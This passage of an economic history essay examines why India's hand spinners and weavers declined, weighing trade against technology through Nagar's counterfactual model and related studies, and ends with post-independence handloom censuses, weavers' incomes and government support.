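| 1880 | 53.3 | 4.0 | 42.8 |
| 1900 | 58.1 | 8.8 | 33.2 |
| 1920 | 49.2 | 28.2 | 22.6 |
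| 1940 | 43.0 | 50.2 | 6.8 |

In 1896 Westland described handloom weavers as poor people who picked up "the scanty crumbs which the mill industry still leaves them". On these figures, they and the people they worked for made more than half of India's cotton cloth by value. The handloom share measured in yards was much lower, about 30 per cent in 1900, because a yard of handwoven cloth was worth more on average.

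These shares depend on prices that Nagar had to derive from an economic model. The model's estimate for the value of handloom cloth in 1940 is 463 million rupees, close to the 1942 government committee's figure of 471 million. The earlier figures have no comparable check, and the 1900 share also relies on the revised estimate of handloom output.

The handloom's 58 per cent is also a share of sales rather than income. The price of a handwoven sari included the yarn, most of which came from mills by 1900, so part of that 58 per cent went to mill owners, yarn dealers and master weavers.

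British manufacturers gained most around the middle of the nineteenth century. Their sales in India were negligible in 1820, but by 1860 imports accounted for nearly 44 per cent of Indian spending on cotton cloth. Then falling prices began to hurt them. In 1880 imports made up more than 60 per cent of India's cloth by area, but their share by value was slightly lower than in 1860. Nagar calls Lancashire "a victim of its own success". Foreign machinery makers also gained from the Indian mills, which imported almost all their equipment.

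### Mill owners, merchants and cotton growers

Few Indians owned any part of a cotton mill. Shares belonged mainly to small business communities, among which Nagar names the Parsis, the Marwaris and Europeans. In December 1895 a member of a Lancashire deputation claimed that most of the capital in Indian mills was English, The Spectator reported. That claim needs better evidence, because it supported the speaker's argument that a weak excise would subsidise English investors in India at the expense of those in England.

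Nagar estimates that labour received about half of the value the mills added to their materials, and that capital received most of the rest. Mill workers earned more than rural workers, though they spent part of the difference on city rents, and in Bombay they successfully resisted wage cuts between the world wars. But mill workers were too few for their wages to make much difference to the people machines had displaced.

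Nagar also estimates that labour's share of all income in India barely changed, falling from 60.6 per cent in 1820 to 60.0 per cent in 1940. This is weak evidence that the gains were evenly shared, because the calculation assumes a fixed labour share within each industry and so reflects only the effect of people moving between industries.

Merchants and master weavers also gained from cheap yarn, though less visibly. A village weaver could buy hand-spun thread in small amounts from a neighbour, but mill yarn came through dealers, and many weavers needed credit to buy it. Gadre describes weavers losing their financial independence to these middlemen. By 1939 most weavers in Madras wove yarn that belonged to someone else. Ownership records don't show how much of the price middlemen kept across India.

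Cotton growers did well when foreign mills competed for their crop. During the American Civil War, the price of cotton at Liverpool rose from under 7 pence a pound in early 1861 to 31.5 pence in July 1864. It later fell, but by Roy's figures Indian cotton exports still fetched about 8 pence a pound in 1870, compared with under 5 in 1850. Farmers expanded cotton growing from about 5 million acres in 1860 to 9.6 million in 1900. Roy finds no sign that the decline of hand spinning seriously hurt them, because Indian and foreign mills bought the cotton instead.

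How much of the money reached ordinary farmers depended on who held the land. In the Bombay Presidency, a major cotton region, about 14 per cent of landholders had more than 25 acres each in 1929, and together they held 52 per cent of the land that Nagar's figures cover. Nearly half of all landholders had less than 5 acres each, and together they held under 9 per cent. These figures include land under every crop and leave out people with no land.

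### Consumers

Cloth buyers were the largest group to gain. By Roy's figures, the average price of imported cloth fell from about 10 pence a yard in 1820 to under 4 pence in 1840 and about 2 pence in 1900. The fall was somewhat smaller for Indian buyers because the rupee lost value against the pound, and a change in the kinds of cloth imported could also have affected the average. But the saving was large, and Indians responded by buying more cloth, with use per head roughly tripling between 1820 and 1940.

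Families did not have to spend a larger share of their budgets to buy more cloth. Clothing took 6 to 7.5 per cent of spending in the Madras budgets that Roy found for 1810, and about 7 per cent across India in 1931. Roy thinks that cheaper cloth explains most of the increase in consumption before about 1850 and that rising incomes contributed later.

Comparisons between rich and poor are less reassuring. Roy converted scattered household surveys into square yards of cloth per person:

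| Place and date | Poor households | Rich households | Roy's average for India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madras, 1810 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 5.1–7.0 |
| Bengal, 1851 | 3.5 | no figure | 6.8 |
| Madras, 1930s | 6.1 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Bihar, 1930s | 3.9 | 22.1 | 15.2 |

By the 1930s, poor households in Madras had increased their use of cloth by about 50%, but the national average had more than doubled. The poor in Bihar used no more cloth than a Madras labourer had in 1810.

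The surveys are weak evidence, though. The 1810 figures come from the budgets of one labourer and one merchant's agent, which witnesses gave to a parliamentary committee. The later figures fit poorly with the national series, since they show rich peasants in Madras using less cloth than the average Indian. This odd result may be partly due to Roy having to convert spending into yards without knowing how prices differed between regions. The rise in average cloth use is well supported, but how it was distributed is much less certain.

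Some weavers gained as consumers while losing as producers. A 1925 survey of nine fairly well-off families of urban handloom weavers found that they bought 8 or 9 yards of cloth per person, more than the average Indian had used a century earlier. But cheap cloth did little to compensate people whose living depended on its price, because buying cloth took up only a small part of the family's budget.

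### Could India have chosen differently?

The nationalist case is about who made the decisions, and it holds even if each duty was small. Britain shut out Indian cottons while its textile makers needed protection, then favoured free trade when its mills had the advantage. Indians could not choose either policy for themselves. Parliament demanded further cuts in India's import duties in 1879, a year of famine, war and deficit. When Lancashire objected to the 1894 law, the government rewrote it within fourteen months, even though its finance member thought much of the complaint was unfounded. Handloom weavers had no comparable power to change a law.

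Free trade also cost the Indian government money that it could have used for relief. In March 1894, the government in London kept cotton off the tariff, although a 5 per cent duty on imported cloth would have raised about 125 lakh rupees. The Indian government suspended its famine insurance grant that year, and Westland expected a deficit of at least 100 to 150 lakhs the following year without the cotton duties. Famine came in 1896, and weavers were among the people most at risk.

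A government answerable to Indians could have opened the market more slowly, or spent the revenue from a tariff on displaced workers. These policies would have mattered most in the decades before 1860, when imports were spreading and India had almost no mills to replace them. A tariff would have kept the price of plain cloth higher and given its weavers more time to change their products.

Tariff protection would also have made everyone else pay more for clothes, and it could not have helped all textile workers at once, because the tax on imported yarn that spinners needed would have raised weavers' costs. The modest duties that London fought over would not have saved either group. The price of imported cloth fell by more than two-thirds over the century, and a duty of 5 per cent could have offset very little of that. A much higher tariff might have kept British cloth out, but it would have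 encouraged Indian merchants to build mills sooner. Economists have used models to try to estimate how many jobs would have survived in that case.

Nagar adds that free trade did not prevent India from industrialising. Indian mills raised their yarn output about sevenfold between 1880 and the turn of the century, with no meaningful protection. This is good evidence against the claim that Britain would not let a colony have factories. The argument is less convincing for weaving, because Indian mills had only about 9 per cent of the cloth market by value in 1900 and reached half only after the First World War had disrupted imports and India had raised its tariffs. The growth of the mills is also little evidence of whether the government could have done more for the hand workers they displaced.

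Indian mill owners displaced Chinese hand spinners much as Lancashire had displaced Indian ones. They specialised in coarse yarn and drove most British yarn out of other Asian markets. Around 1900 India's net yarn exports were about 240 million pounds a year. Nagar estimates that this equalled the output of 6.49 million full-time hand spinners, at 37 pounds each a year, which is more spinners than India itself lost.

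That figure is a better measure of the exports' size than of the number of Chinese jobs lost. It is based on the assumption that every pound of Indian yarn replaced a pound that someone in China would have spun by hand, but cheap yarn probably led people to use more of it. Nagar rejects the same assumption when Indrajit Ray applies it to British cloth in Bengal. Exports in the 1890s were also lower, at 160 to 200 million pounds a year, equal to the output of 4.3 to 5.4 million spinners, and some of the yarn went to countries other than China. Still, Indian ownership of the mills did not help Chinese women who could no longer sell their yarn.

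After the First World War, Chinese tariffs and more productive Japanese mills cut into that trade. In 1896 Westland had reported that India's mill owners wanted only equal treatment with Manchester. After the war, they allied themselves with the nationalist movement and campaigned for tariffs, using the ruin of the hand workers as one of their arguments. When a student asked the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall to support protection for the mills as an "infant" industry, Marshall replied that an industry with a quarter of a million workers could not be called an infant.

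## Economic models: was it trade or technology?

In 1900 India's net imports of cotton cloth were 2,118 million square yards. By Nagar's estimates of output per worker, making that cloth would have taken about 5.3 million handloom weavers, or about 111,000 weavers in Indian mills. A ban on imports could therefore have saved a great many jobs or very few, depending on whether India would still have had mills. Indians would have bought much less cloth at handloom prices, so neither figure is a realistic forecast. To allow for that, economists estimate what would have happened if one condition had been different (a counterfactual), and work out wages, prices and employment together.

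### Dear grain and cheap cloth

Clingingsmith and Williamson think the Indian textile industry was becoming less competitive before British factories could have hurt it, mainly because food became more expensive. Their model divides the economy into grain, cloth, and export crops such as indigo, opium and raw cotton. Cloth and export crops sell at world prices, which Indian producers can't influence. Grain isn't traded internationally, so its price depends on Indian harvests.

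The argument starts with poorer harvests, which raised grain prices. Most workers earned little more than they needed to eat, so money wages had to rise too. Cloth producers could not pass on the extra cost, because the world price of cloth did not depend on the price of Indian grain. Later, British producers became more efficient and the world price fell, so Indian producers earned less for the same cloth. Both changes raise the own-wage, which is the money wage divided by the price of cloth. Producers then employ fewer people, and labour moves to farming, especially to export crops if their prices are rising faster than wages.

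In the model, the number of textile workers equals (p × T ÷ w)^(1 ÷ (1 − γ)). Here p is the price of cloth, w is the money wage, T is the state of technology, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output grows when producers take on more labour. The exponent is therefore greater than 1, so if the own-wage (w ÷ p) doubles and technology stays the same, textile employment falls by more than half.

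Clingingsmith and Williamson give two reasons why grain became more expensive. After the Mughal empire broke up in the eighteenth century, the states that replaced it took a larger share of the crop, often half or more, and their wars drew men and bullocks away from farming. Droughts also became more common. Their fifty-year moving average in India rose from about one year in ten around 1735 to four in ten around 1813.

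Price changes were consistent with this argument. By 1805–10 a piece of cloth bought less than a fifth as much grain as in 1765–70. The own-wage roughly doubled between 1770 and 1810, and more than doubled again by 1850. Cloth also lost about 80 per cent of its value against export crops between 1780 and 1810, which gave workers a reason to switch to growing those crops. Clingingsmith and Williamson conclude that most of the decline came between 1750 and 1860. They blame expensive grain for the losses up to about 1810 and cheap British cloth for most of the losses after that.

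But the wage data are very sparse. Clingingsmith and Williamson had wages for 1750, 1807, 1816 and 1850, mostly from north India, and drew straight lines between them. They had none for most of the period in which the own-wage first doubled. Their cloth prices up to 1820 are for muslins and calicoes arriving in London, and the later ones are American prices for cotton cloth. Neither is good evidence of what a villager paid for a coarse dhoti.

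The figures are also hard to reconcile. If cloth lost four-fifths of its value in grain, and wages only doubled when measured in cloth, then a worker's wages in 1810 bought about 40 per cent as much grain as in 1770. But the model requires wages to have kept up with grain prices. Grain prices varied a lot from year to year, so the choice of years may explain some of the discrepancy.

*Globalization and the Great Divergence* (Williamson, 2008) supports the case for domestic causes by comparing India with other poor regions. A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. If cheap British manufactures were the main cause of the decline in Indian weaving, India's terms of trade should have improved greatly as its imports became cheaper. They improved by only 15 per cent between 1800 and 1870, while those of Latin America, the Middle East and South-East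 Asia rose by between 231 and 270 per cent. But cotton cloth also made up a third of India's exports by value in 1811, so a fall in the price of cloth lowered both export and import prices. The ratio could therefore stay fairly steady while the price of weavers' cloth collapsed.

### What the yarn figures say about the timing

Nagar's main objection to this account is that yarn use did not collapse before 1860. High grain prices might have made Bengal's cloth less competitive in the eighteenth century while the East India Company's tax-funded purchases kept yarn use up. But that would not explain why Bengal's yarn use grew between 1815 and the 1860s, or why the amount going into cloth for Indian customers passed its eighteenth-century peak. Nagar also doubts that the Mughals had contributed enough to farming for their fall to matter much.

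The all-India estimates raise the same problem. If the own-wage more than doubled between 1810 and 1850, the model implies that textile employment more than halved, but Nagar's estimates show almost no fall in the number of handloom weavers between 1820 and 1860. Even with the larger cotton acreage for 1840, the fall would have been less than 40 per cent.

Williamson's import figures also point to a later date. India was still a net exporter of textiles in 1800, and imports supplied only 5 per cent of its home market in 1833. By 1877 they supplied between 58 and 65 per cent. Some of that increase came before 1860, but Indian producers still supplied most of the home market well into the period when the weavers are said to have been ruined.

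The model probably predicts too large a fall because it treats all cloth as one product with a world price. Most Indian cloth never left the country, and a weaver of coarse village cloth may have been able to charge more when food prices rose. The model also ignores the effect of cheap mill yarn on weavers' costs. Clingingsmith and Williamson reply that cheap yarn helped weavers everywhere and so gave Indians no advantage over imported cloth. That is a fair point about competitiveness, but cheaper yarn still offset part of the fall in cloth prices.

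Nagar accepts that some relative deindustrialization probably occurred before 1860, because the population was growing and exports had declined. High grain prices may well have contributed to the fall in exports, but there is much less reason to think that they put India's weavers out of work.

### High wages and British machines

While Clingingsmith and Williamson emphasise rising wages in India, Broadberry and Gupta's *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700-1850* (2009) starts with wages in Britain, which were more than four times as high as India's in the early eighteenth century. According to an earlier version of the study, *Cotton Textiles and the Great Divergence*, British producers could not afford to copy India's labour-intensive methods, so they looked for ways to save labour. Output per worker eventually rose so much that labour cost less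 per unit of output than in India.

Suppose a British worker earns four times as much as an Indian one. If the British worker makes three times as much yarn, the labour in each pound of yarn costs a third more in Britain than in India. If new machinery raises the British worker's output to six times the Indian worker's, the labour costs a third less than in India, even though neither wage has changed.

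The advantage had begun to shift to Britain by the late eighteenth century. Rising raw cotton costs then delayed the shift, which Broadberry and Gupta say was completed after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. This timing fits the collapse of Dacca's export trade.

The wage gap also casts doubt on part of Clingingsmith and Williamson's evidence. They calculate that England's own-wage in textiles, relative to India's, fell from 100 in 1775 to 26 in 1845. If English wages started at four times the Indian level and cloth cost the same in both countries, money wages would have been about equal by 1845. In fact they were far apart. A British cotton factory worker on 10 shillings a week in 1820 earned about 250 rupees a year, while a day labourer in Bihar around 1810 earned about 8. Part of the problem may be that the English series uses the price of clothing in general, while the Indian one uses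 the price of cotton cloth, which probably fell faster.

In Broadberry and Gupta's account, trade and technology are hard to separate even at the beginning. British manufacturers saw from imports of fashionable Indian cloth that there was a market worth entering, and high wages pushed them towards machinery. So the machines that later displaced Indian spinners were partly a response to India's exports.

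### Nagar's two Indias without trade

Nagar's model estimates how many people would have worked in textiles between 1820 and 1940 if India had had no foreign trade. It divides workers among growing cotton, spinning, weaving cloth that competed with factory cloth, weaving cloth that faced little factory competition, and everything else, which it treats as farming. It assumes that consumers spend a roughly constant share of their income on cloth and buy the two kinds in fixed proportions. Nagar first sets the productivity of each activity to match the historical estimates, then removes trade and finds the prices at which Indians would buy exactly what India produced.

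Nagar's thesis compares the real India with two imagined ones. In the first, which Nagar calls "Gandhian", people go on spinning and weaving by early nineteenth-century methods. In the second, India gets spinning and weaving mills in 1880 that are as productive as the real ones, and handloom weavers improve their methods as they did in reality. The difference between the two imagined Indias is the effect of technology, and the difference between the second and the real India is the effect of trade.

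| Year | Actual weavers | No trade, modern methods from 1880 | No trade, old methods | Fewer because of technology | Fewer because of trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 2.52 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 1840 | 2.37 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1860 | 2.36 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1880 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 3.30 | 1.45 | 0.16 |
| 1900 | 2.87 | 3.23 | 4.66 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| 1920 | 2.52 | 2.89 | 5.24 | 2.35 | 0.38 |
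| 1940 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 6.48 | 3.95 | 0.25 |

These numbers are in millions and include mill weavers. The "actual" figures up to 1860 come from the model and are as much as 8 per cent lower than Nagar's direct estimates.

In 1900 India had about 1.79 million fewer weavers than it would have had with neither trade nor new technology. Trade explains about 0.36 million of that gap, or a fifth, and technology explains the rest. India still had more weavers in 1900 than in 1820, and most of the gap consists of jobs that a growing population would have created if it had still needed handmade cloth, rather than jobs that weavers lost. Without trade and new technology, people would also have had far less cloth to wear.

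The technology column includes improvements to the handloom as well as power looms. Weavers in the Gandhian India never adopt the flying shuttle, so by 1940 much of the gap comes from handloom improvements.

For hand spinning, the model gives trade an even smaller role. The number of spinners collapses between 1860 and 1900 both in reality and in the model's India with mills but no foreign trade. Nagar partly builds in this result by assuming that only mills spin yarn in that scenario from 1880. But trade figures support the conclusion independently of the model. India was already a net exporter of yarn by 1880, so its own mills could have replaced the remaining spinners without imports.

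### Testing the result

Before 1880 the two imagined Indias are identical, because neither has any machines. Trade therefore accounts for the whole gap in the model, including all of the 690,000 missing weavers in 1860. In 1880 it accounts for only 155,000, although net cloth imports had risen from 825 to 1,332 million square yards. The figure drops because Nagar assumes that the closed India gets its mills in 1880, not because imports had become less harmful. If the mills had arrived in 1900 instead, trade would account for the entire gap of 1.61 million in 1880.

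The earlier date is plausible, since Indian merchants had been building mills since the 1850s and would have had more reason to build them without foreign competition. But Indian mills wove only 124 million square yards in 1880. To supply all the machine-made cloth Indians bought that year, they would have had to weave nearly twelve times as much.

They would also have needed machinery from abroad, and many of their first managers and skilled workers came from the West. A country with no trade would have had to learn to build spindles, looms and steam engines. Nagar acknowledges that this makes the mills in the closed India too productive. Somewhat worse machines would not change the result much, because the mills could still have undercut plain handwoven cloth. With no machines at all, though, the whole loss would count as an effect of trade. The closed India is therefore more like a country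 that bans foreign cloth but still buys foreign machinery.

Without trade, India also stops exporting raw cotton. Nagar thinks these exports probably hurt handloom weavers more than any other part of trade, by raising the price of yarn. So some of the 0.36 million jobs attributed to trade in 1900 would have come from keeping Indian cotton at home, not from keeping British cloth out, and no tariff on cloth could have saved them.

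The model also assumes that people bought the two kinds of cloth in fixed proportions, so a family that buys more cheap mill cloth also buys more handloom cloth, however much the relative prices change. In the model, this protects weavers of factory-resistant cloth from both British and Indian mills. If some families gave up handwoven saris for cheap printed ones, machines destroyed more jobs than the model shows. That would probably change the total loss more than its division between trade and technology, since Indian mills could have sold printed saris to those families just as British mills did.

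Nagar's data for 1900 to 1938 are consistent with fixed proportions, but the choice to assume them also depends on the revised figure for handloom output in 1900. Earlier drafts of the thesis used a more flexible relationship between the two kinds of cloth, and Nagar switched to fixed proportions after raising that figure.

Other simplifications make trade look more harmful than it was. The model makes imports too easy to replace because it treats British and Indian mill cloth as the same product, although British manufacturers mostly used longer cotton fibres. Its treatment of mill profits also exaggerates how much India gained from making its own cloth. Nagar kept these simplifications so that the model would not be biased in favour of technology as the explanation.

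The split between trade and technology also depends on whether the border is drawn around India or around a province. In 1939 the Bombay Presidency had about 58 per cent of India's cotton mill jobs, while Bihar and Orissa together had two mills. Closing India's ports would not have protected a weaver in Bihar from cloth made in Bombay. In the national model, that weaver's loss is an effect of technology, but the competing cloth still came from outside Bihar, where most of the new mill jobs were.

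On balance, Nagar's case is convincing for hand spinning and for weaving after 1900. For weaving in the mid-nineteenth century, the model can't separate the effects of trade and technology, because British machines were hurting Indian weavers through trade.

### More cloth and fewer weavers

Trade is an especially poor explanation for the fall in the number of handloom weavers between 1900 and 1940, because India's net cloth imports shrank by three-quarters over those years.

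Between 1900 and 1940, handloom output rose by 70 per cent, from 1,144 to 1,945 million square yards. Output per weaver rose by about 130 per cent, from 403 to 926 square yards a year. Dividing total output by output per weaver shows that the number of weavers fell by about 26 per cent (170 ÷ 2.3, or about 74 weavers in 1940 for every 100 in 1900). To keep 2.84 million people in work, as in 1900, weavers would have had to sell about 2,630 million square yards in 1940, 685 million more than they did.

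Higher output per weaver makes cloth cheaper, and cheaper cloth attracts more buyers. But weaving is only part of the cost. Suppose a piece of cloth sells for 10 annas, half of it for yarn and half for weaving. If weavers make 2.3 times as much cloth and earn the same income, the weaving in each piece now costs about 2.2 annas instead of 5. The yarn still costs 5 annas, so the price falls by 28 per cent, to about 7.2 annas. Sales would have to rise by 130 per cent to keep everyone employed.

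If demand was inelastic, as Nagar thinks, the 28 per cent fall in price in this example would raise sales by less than 28 per cent, and at least 44 per cent of the weavers would lose their work. The actual fall in employment was smaller, partly because India's population grew by about a third, so there were more people to clothe. Total cloth consumption rose by 69 per cent between 1900 and 1940, almost exactly the same percentage as handloom output, so handlooms did not win customers from the mills.

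The size of the actual fall is uncertain, but the same arithmetic applies to any work where tools raise output per person. In programming with AI, for example, the number of jobs depends partly on how much more software people want.

A weaver could still gain by buying a flying shuttle before the neighbours did, because they could double their output and sell it at nearly the old price. Once most of the neighbours had one too, the price fell, and a weaver who had kept the old shuttle earned less for the same work. The Koshtis who burned their flying shuttles therefore had some reason to do so.

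### Would protection have built industrial skill?

Nagar's model is static. It calculates each year separately, so keeping out imports in 1860 can't make Indian workers or managers better at their jobs in 1880. The model therefore leaves out the usual argument for protecting a new industry, that it needs time to learn before it can compete.

The First World War provides a partial test, because it more than halved India's imports from Britain in real terms. Bonfatti and Brey (2020), in *Trade disruption, industrialisation, and the setting sun of British colonial rule*, studied up to 235 Indian districts. For each product, they measured how India's net exports to Britain changed between 1913 and 1917. They used 1911 employment records to see which districts already had many workers making the most affected products. The war suddenly protected only the districts that made goods Britain stopped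 sending.

The more exposed districts gained industrial jobs faster between 1911 and 1921. Bonfatti and Brey estimate that the trade disruption accounted for 29 to 40 per cent of the growth in industrial employment over that decade. The exposed districts were still more industrialised in 1926, 1936 and 1951, after trade had resumed, which suggests that the benefits of protection outlasted it. According to a summary of Bonfatti and Brey's revised study, the fall in imports produced this effect, and changes in exports had no effect by 1921.

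The researchers think Indian firms had learned to produce more efficiently. The wartime disruption increased the number of Indian managers and Indian-owned firms, but not British ones. Learning could explain this difference because British managers presumably had less to learn. Easier credit or friendlier government policy should have helped both groups. Workplace accidents also rose in the exposed districts and returned to their pre-war level by 1921, as they might if new workers were getting used to the machines. But wartime pressure to produce more could have caused the same pattern, so the evidence on managers and owners is more persuasive.

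Bonfatti and Brey conclude in the abstract of their published article that liberal trade policies "may not have been optimal for colonial India". This challenges the view that free trade did little harm to Indian industry. But the study compares districts with each other, and some of the growth in the exposed districts may have come at the expense of the rest. It also covers a few years when India already had experienced mill owners and a large cotton industry, so the same protection in 1830 might have produced much less learning.

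Even during the war, protection and access to machinery could conflict. Bonfatti and Brey cite a 2020 study by Liu, which found that wartime disruption encouraged new firms to enter Chinese textile manufacturing, but that they entered a few years late because they had trouble importing machines. Nagar's closed-India scenario assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise.

Nagar (2026), in *Why Was India Able to Beat Britain At Jute But Not Cotton*, doubts that tariff protection would have helped India's cotton mills learn much. The industry had grown large without tariffs, yet it produced few innovations of its own, while Japan's started decades later and soon became more inventive. Indian mill workers also tended fewer machines each than workers in competing countries, which cancelled much of the advantage of low wages. Nagar compares cotton with jute, a coarse fibre used for sacking. India's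 jute mills decisively beat Britain's without tariff protection. This shows that an Indian industry could succeed under free trade, but it doesn't rule out that a tariff would have helped the cotton mills.

A more successful mill industry would have done little to help hand spinners and weavers of plain cloth. Bonfatti and Brey also cite a 2018 study by Juhász, which found that French producers adopted mechanised cotton spinning faster where the Napoleonic Wars shielded them from British competition. If protection had worked the same way in India, hand spinners there would have lost their customers sooner. By 1940, when India imported little cloth, its mills made two-thirds of the cloth produced in the country and employed about 176,000 weavers.

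## Surveys since independence: protected work at low pay

Colonial governments had taxed handlooms or left them alone, but the government that took office in 1947 wanted them to survive. *Handloom Weavers* (Srinivasulu, 2025) describes how nationalists had made handwoven cloth a symbol of India's independence, and later governments kept supporting weavers largely because the trade employed so many people in the countryside. Surveys since then show that a great many people still weave by hand, most for very little money.

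### How small power looms escaped the limits

From the 1950s the government limited the number of looms that cotton mills could install, to leave part of the growing market to hand weavers. It also promoted cooperatives, which weavers had begun to form before independence to bypass the master weavers and moneylenders who controlled their trade. A 1985 law reserved certain articles for handlooms. According to the Press Information Bureau's *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026), a government account of the trade, the law covers 11 articles, and officials inspect power-loom workshops to stop them from making them.

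Owners could get around the limits on mills by putting a few power looms in a shed, where they made similar cloth and were harder to supervise. Srinivasulu reports that the number of power looms in India rose from 150,000 in 1963 to 309,000 in 1975. A committee of the Planning Commission, which drew up India's five-year plans, estimated that each additional power loom displaced six handlooms. At that rate, the increase would have displaced about 950,000 handlooms. The true number may be lower, because a fixed ratio ignores the extra cloth people buy when it gets cheaper.

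Some weaving families, such as those who owned workshops in Surat and Bhiwandi, gained from power looms. According to NCAER (2025), an Indian economic research institute, power looms make about 58 per cent of the country's cloth, in some 385,000 units. A minister listing the handloom trade's problems for the Lok Sabha (2011), the lower house of India's parliament, named competition from mills and power looms first.

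The 1985 law also suggests that machines had become more capable. It would have been unnecessary if machines couldn't make the reserved articles at a competitive price, so by 1985 the handloom had probably lost much of its old advantage in patterned and bordered cloth.

### Cheaper yarn and labels

The government now pays the freight on weavers' yarn and takes 15 per cent off the price of some kinds, up to a limit. The discount raises income by about 15 per cent for independent weavers who spend as much on yarn as they earn after paying for it. Weavers who use a master weaver's yarn gain only if the master weaver passes the saving on.

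Labels are meant to help buyers tell handwoven cloth from copies. The Handloom Mark, introduced in 2006, certifies that cloth is handwoven. By June 2026 the government had issued 29,402 registrations, and 815 shops sold labelled goods. In addition, 106 handloom products have geographical indications, which legally protect the name of a cloth made in a particular place. A label can raise the price of a sari, but it doesn't determine who gets the extra money.

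All this support comes to little per worker. The two main handloom schemes have a combined budget of 4.05 billion rupees for 2026–27, or about 1,150 rupees for each worker in the latest census. That is three or four days' pay, not much more generous than the relief on yarn duties in 1896.

### How many people still weave

Indian officials have taken four handloom censuses, the first in 1987–88. These are the main results of the other three:

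| | 1995–96 | 2009–10 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers and allied workers (millions) | 6.55 | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Weavers only (millions) | 3.47 | no figure | 2.67 |
| Handlooms (millions) | 3.49 | 2.38 | 2.82 |
| Handloom households (millions) | no figure | 2.78 | 3.14 |
| Women (% of workers) | no figure | 78 | 72 |

Allied workers wind yarn, prepare warps, and dye or finish cloth. The total for 1995–96 comes from a minister's statement reported in Fibre2Fashion's *Number of Indian handloom workers down nearly 34%* (2012). The other early figures come from ministers' statements to Parliament, in the Ministry of Textiles' *Census for Handloom Sector* (2006) and *Census for Handloom and Powerloom Sectors* (2011).

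The recorded number of workers in the trade fell by almost half in 24 years. Nearly three-quarters of that loss was among allied workers, whose number fell from about 3.1 million to 0.85 million, while the number of weavers fell by only 23 per cent. Some of the allied work may have disappeared, but the figures would look the same if census takers had become stricter about whom they counted as an allied worker.

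The two latest censuses are especially hard to reconcile. Between them the number of looms rose by 19 per cent and the number of households by 13 per cent, while the number of workers fell by 19 per cent. NCAER's *Counting Handloom Weavers in India* calls the difference between households and workers "quite puzzling" and suggests that people may have been weaving more intensively. By its figures, average days worked per person rose from 183 a year to 208. If so, total days worked fell by only about 8 per cent. But the ministry told Parliament in 2011 that weavers averaged 234 days in 2009–10. On that figure, people were weaving fewer days a year by 2019–20, and total days worked fell by about 28 per cent.

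The latest census may also have missed relatives who help at home. It counted only 1.12 workers per household, down from 1.56, whereas Nagar assumes two people for each loom in the colonial period.

India's labour force survey gives a much lower total of 1.45 million weavers, even though it includes power loom weavers. NCAER's researchers note that the survey misses many seasonal migrants. It may also miss women who weave mostly for their own families and don't think of it as their job. Whether handlooms support 3.5 million livelihoods or far fewer therefore depends on how much weaving someone must do for it to count as a livelihood.

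Assam has 36 per cent of all handloom workers, and 92 per cent of those are women, according to the state figures in the Ministry of Textiles' *Handloom Census* (2024). In Tamil Nadu, Andhra Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh, about half are women. Sanjiv Phansalkar, a former professor of rural management, explains the difference in Village Square's *Are handlooms in rural India only capable of weaving poverty?* He writes that rural women in Assam still weave part-time, partly to make their own clothes and the cotton cloths they give to guests.

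The censuses don't really support Phansalkar's view that the north-east's dominance is a sign of steep decline elsewhere. The north-eastern states already had about 56 per cent of India's weavers in 1995–96, even without figures for three of them, and had 53 per cent of all handloom workers in 2019–20. The workforce did shrink in some other places. Tamil Nadu had about 320,000 weavers in 1995–96, but only 244,000 weavers and allied workers combined by 2019–20.

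### What the work pays

In 2009–10 the average handloom household earned 36,498 rupees a year, or about 3,040 a month, according to Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020). Ten years later, 67 per cent of households still earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, and another 26 per cent earned between 5,000 and 10,000. Prices rose considerably over the decade, so a household whose monthly income rose from 3,000 rupees to just under 5,000 may have been no better off. These income bands cover every kind of handloom household, including those in Assam that weave mainly for their own use, so they are a poor guide to what full-time weavers earn.

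*Rethinking the Digital Shift for Weavers and Handloom Collectives* (Choudhary, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey that asked 1,236 weavers in Assam, Tamil Nadu, Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal about their income from the trade itself. The median weaver earned 6,000 rupees a month (about 73 US dollars) from weaving and related work, and 70 per cent described low wages as a major problem. If these weavers worked the census average of 208 days a year, they earned about 346 rupees a day, and their monthly income was low partly because they had work for only four days a week.

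The Ministry of Textiles told Parliament that the Minimum Wages Act does not cover handloom weaving because it is mainly a household activity. Phansalkar claims that weavers earn less than half the official minimum wage, even on expensive silk saris, but gives no survey figures for this. The claim is easier to believe if the payment for a sari also covers the work of a relative who winds the yarn.

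The newest official figures are more encouraging. The Press Information Bureau reports that weavers who received electronic jacquards, which control the warp threads digitally, increased their daily output by 55 per cent, their daily pay from 360 to 560 rupees and their monthly income from 9,600 to 15,000 rupees. But these weavers already earned much more than the median in the 2023 survey before they got the equipment, and the Bureau does not compare them with similar weavers who went without it.

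Pay rose almost exactly as much as output, so these weavers still earned about the same price per piece. Early users of the flying shuttle had the same advantage, but lost it once their neighbours also had the shuttle. Whether incomes stay at 15,000 rupees will depend on how many more decorated saris people buy as the equipment spreads.

The figures for new worksheds, which the government also subsidises, are harder to interpret. Daily earnings rose by 42 per cent, from 328 to 465 rupees, but working hours rose by 60 per cent. If that means hours per day, pay per hour fell by about 11 per cent. If it means hours per month, pay per hour rose by about 13 per cent, because people also worked 28 per cent more days. Either way, much of the improvement came from people working longer, which is still a gain for someone who could not weave enough hours in a dark or crowded house.

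### Who gets the price of a sari

Suppose a shop sells a silk sari for 12,000 rupees, and weaving it takes ten days. At 360 rupees a day, the weaver's household gets 3,600 rupees, or 30 per cent of the price. The other 8,400 pays for the silk, the dyeing and transport, the shop's rent and unsold stock, and the profits of everyone who handled the sari. The price and the ten days are invented, but they show how people who weave expensive saris can earn little. Raising the household's pay by half would add 1,800 rupees, or 15 per cent, to the price if everyone else took the same amount as before. Many buyers might accept that increase, but weavers rarely meet them.

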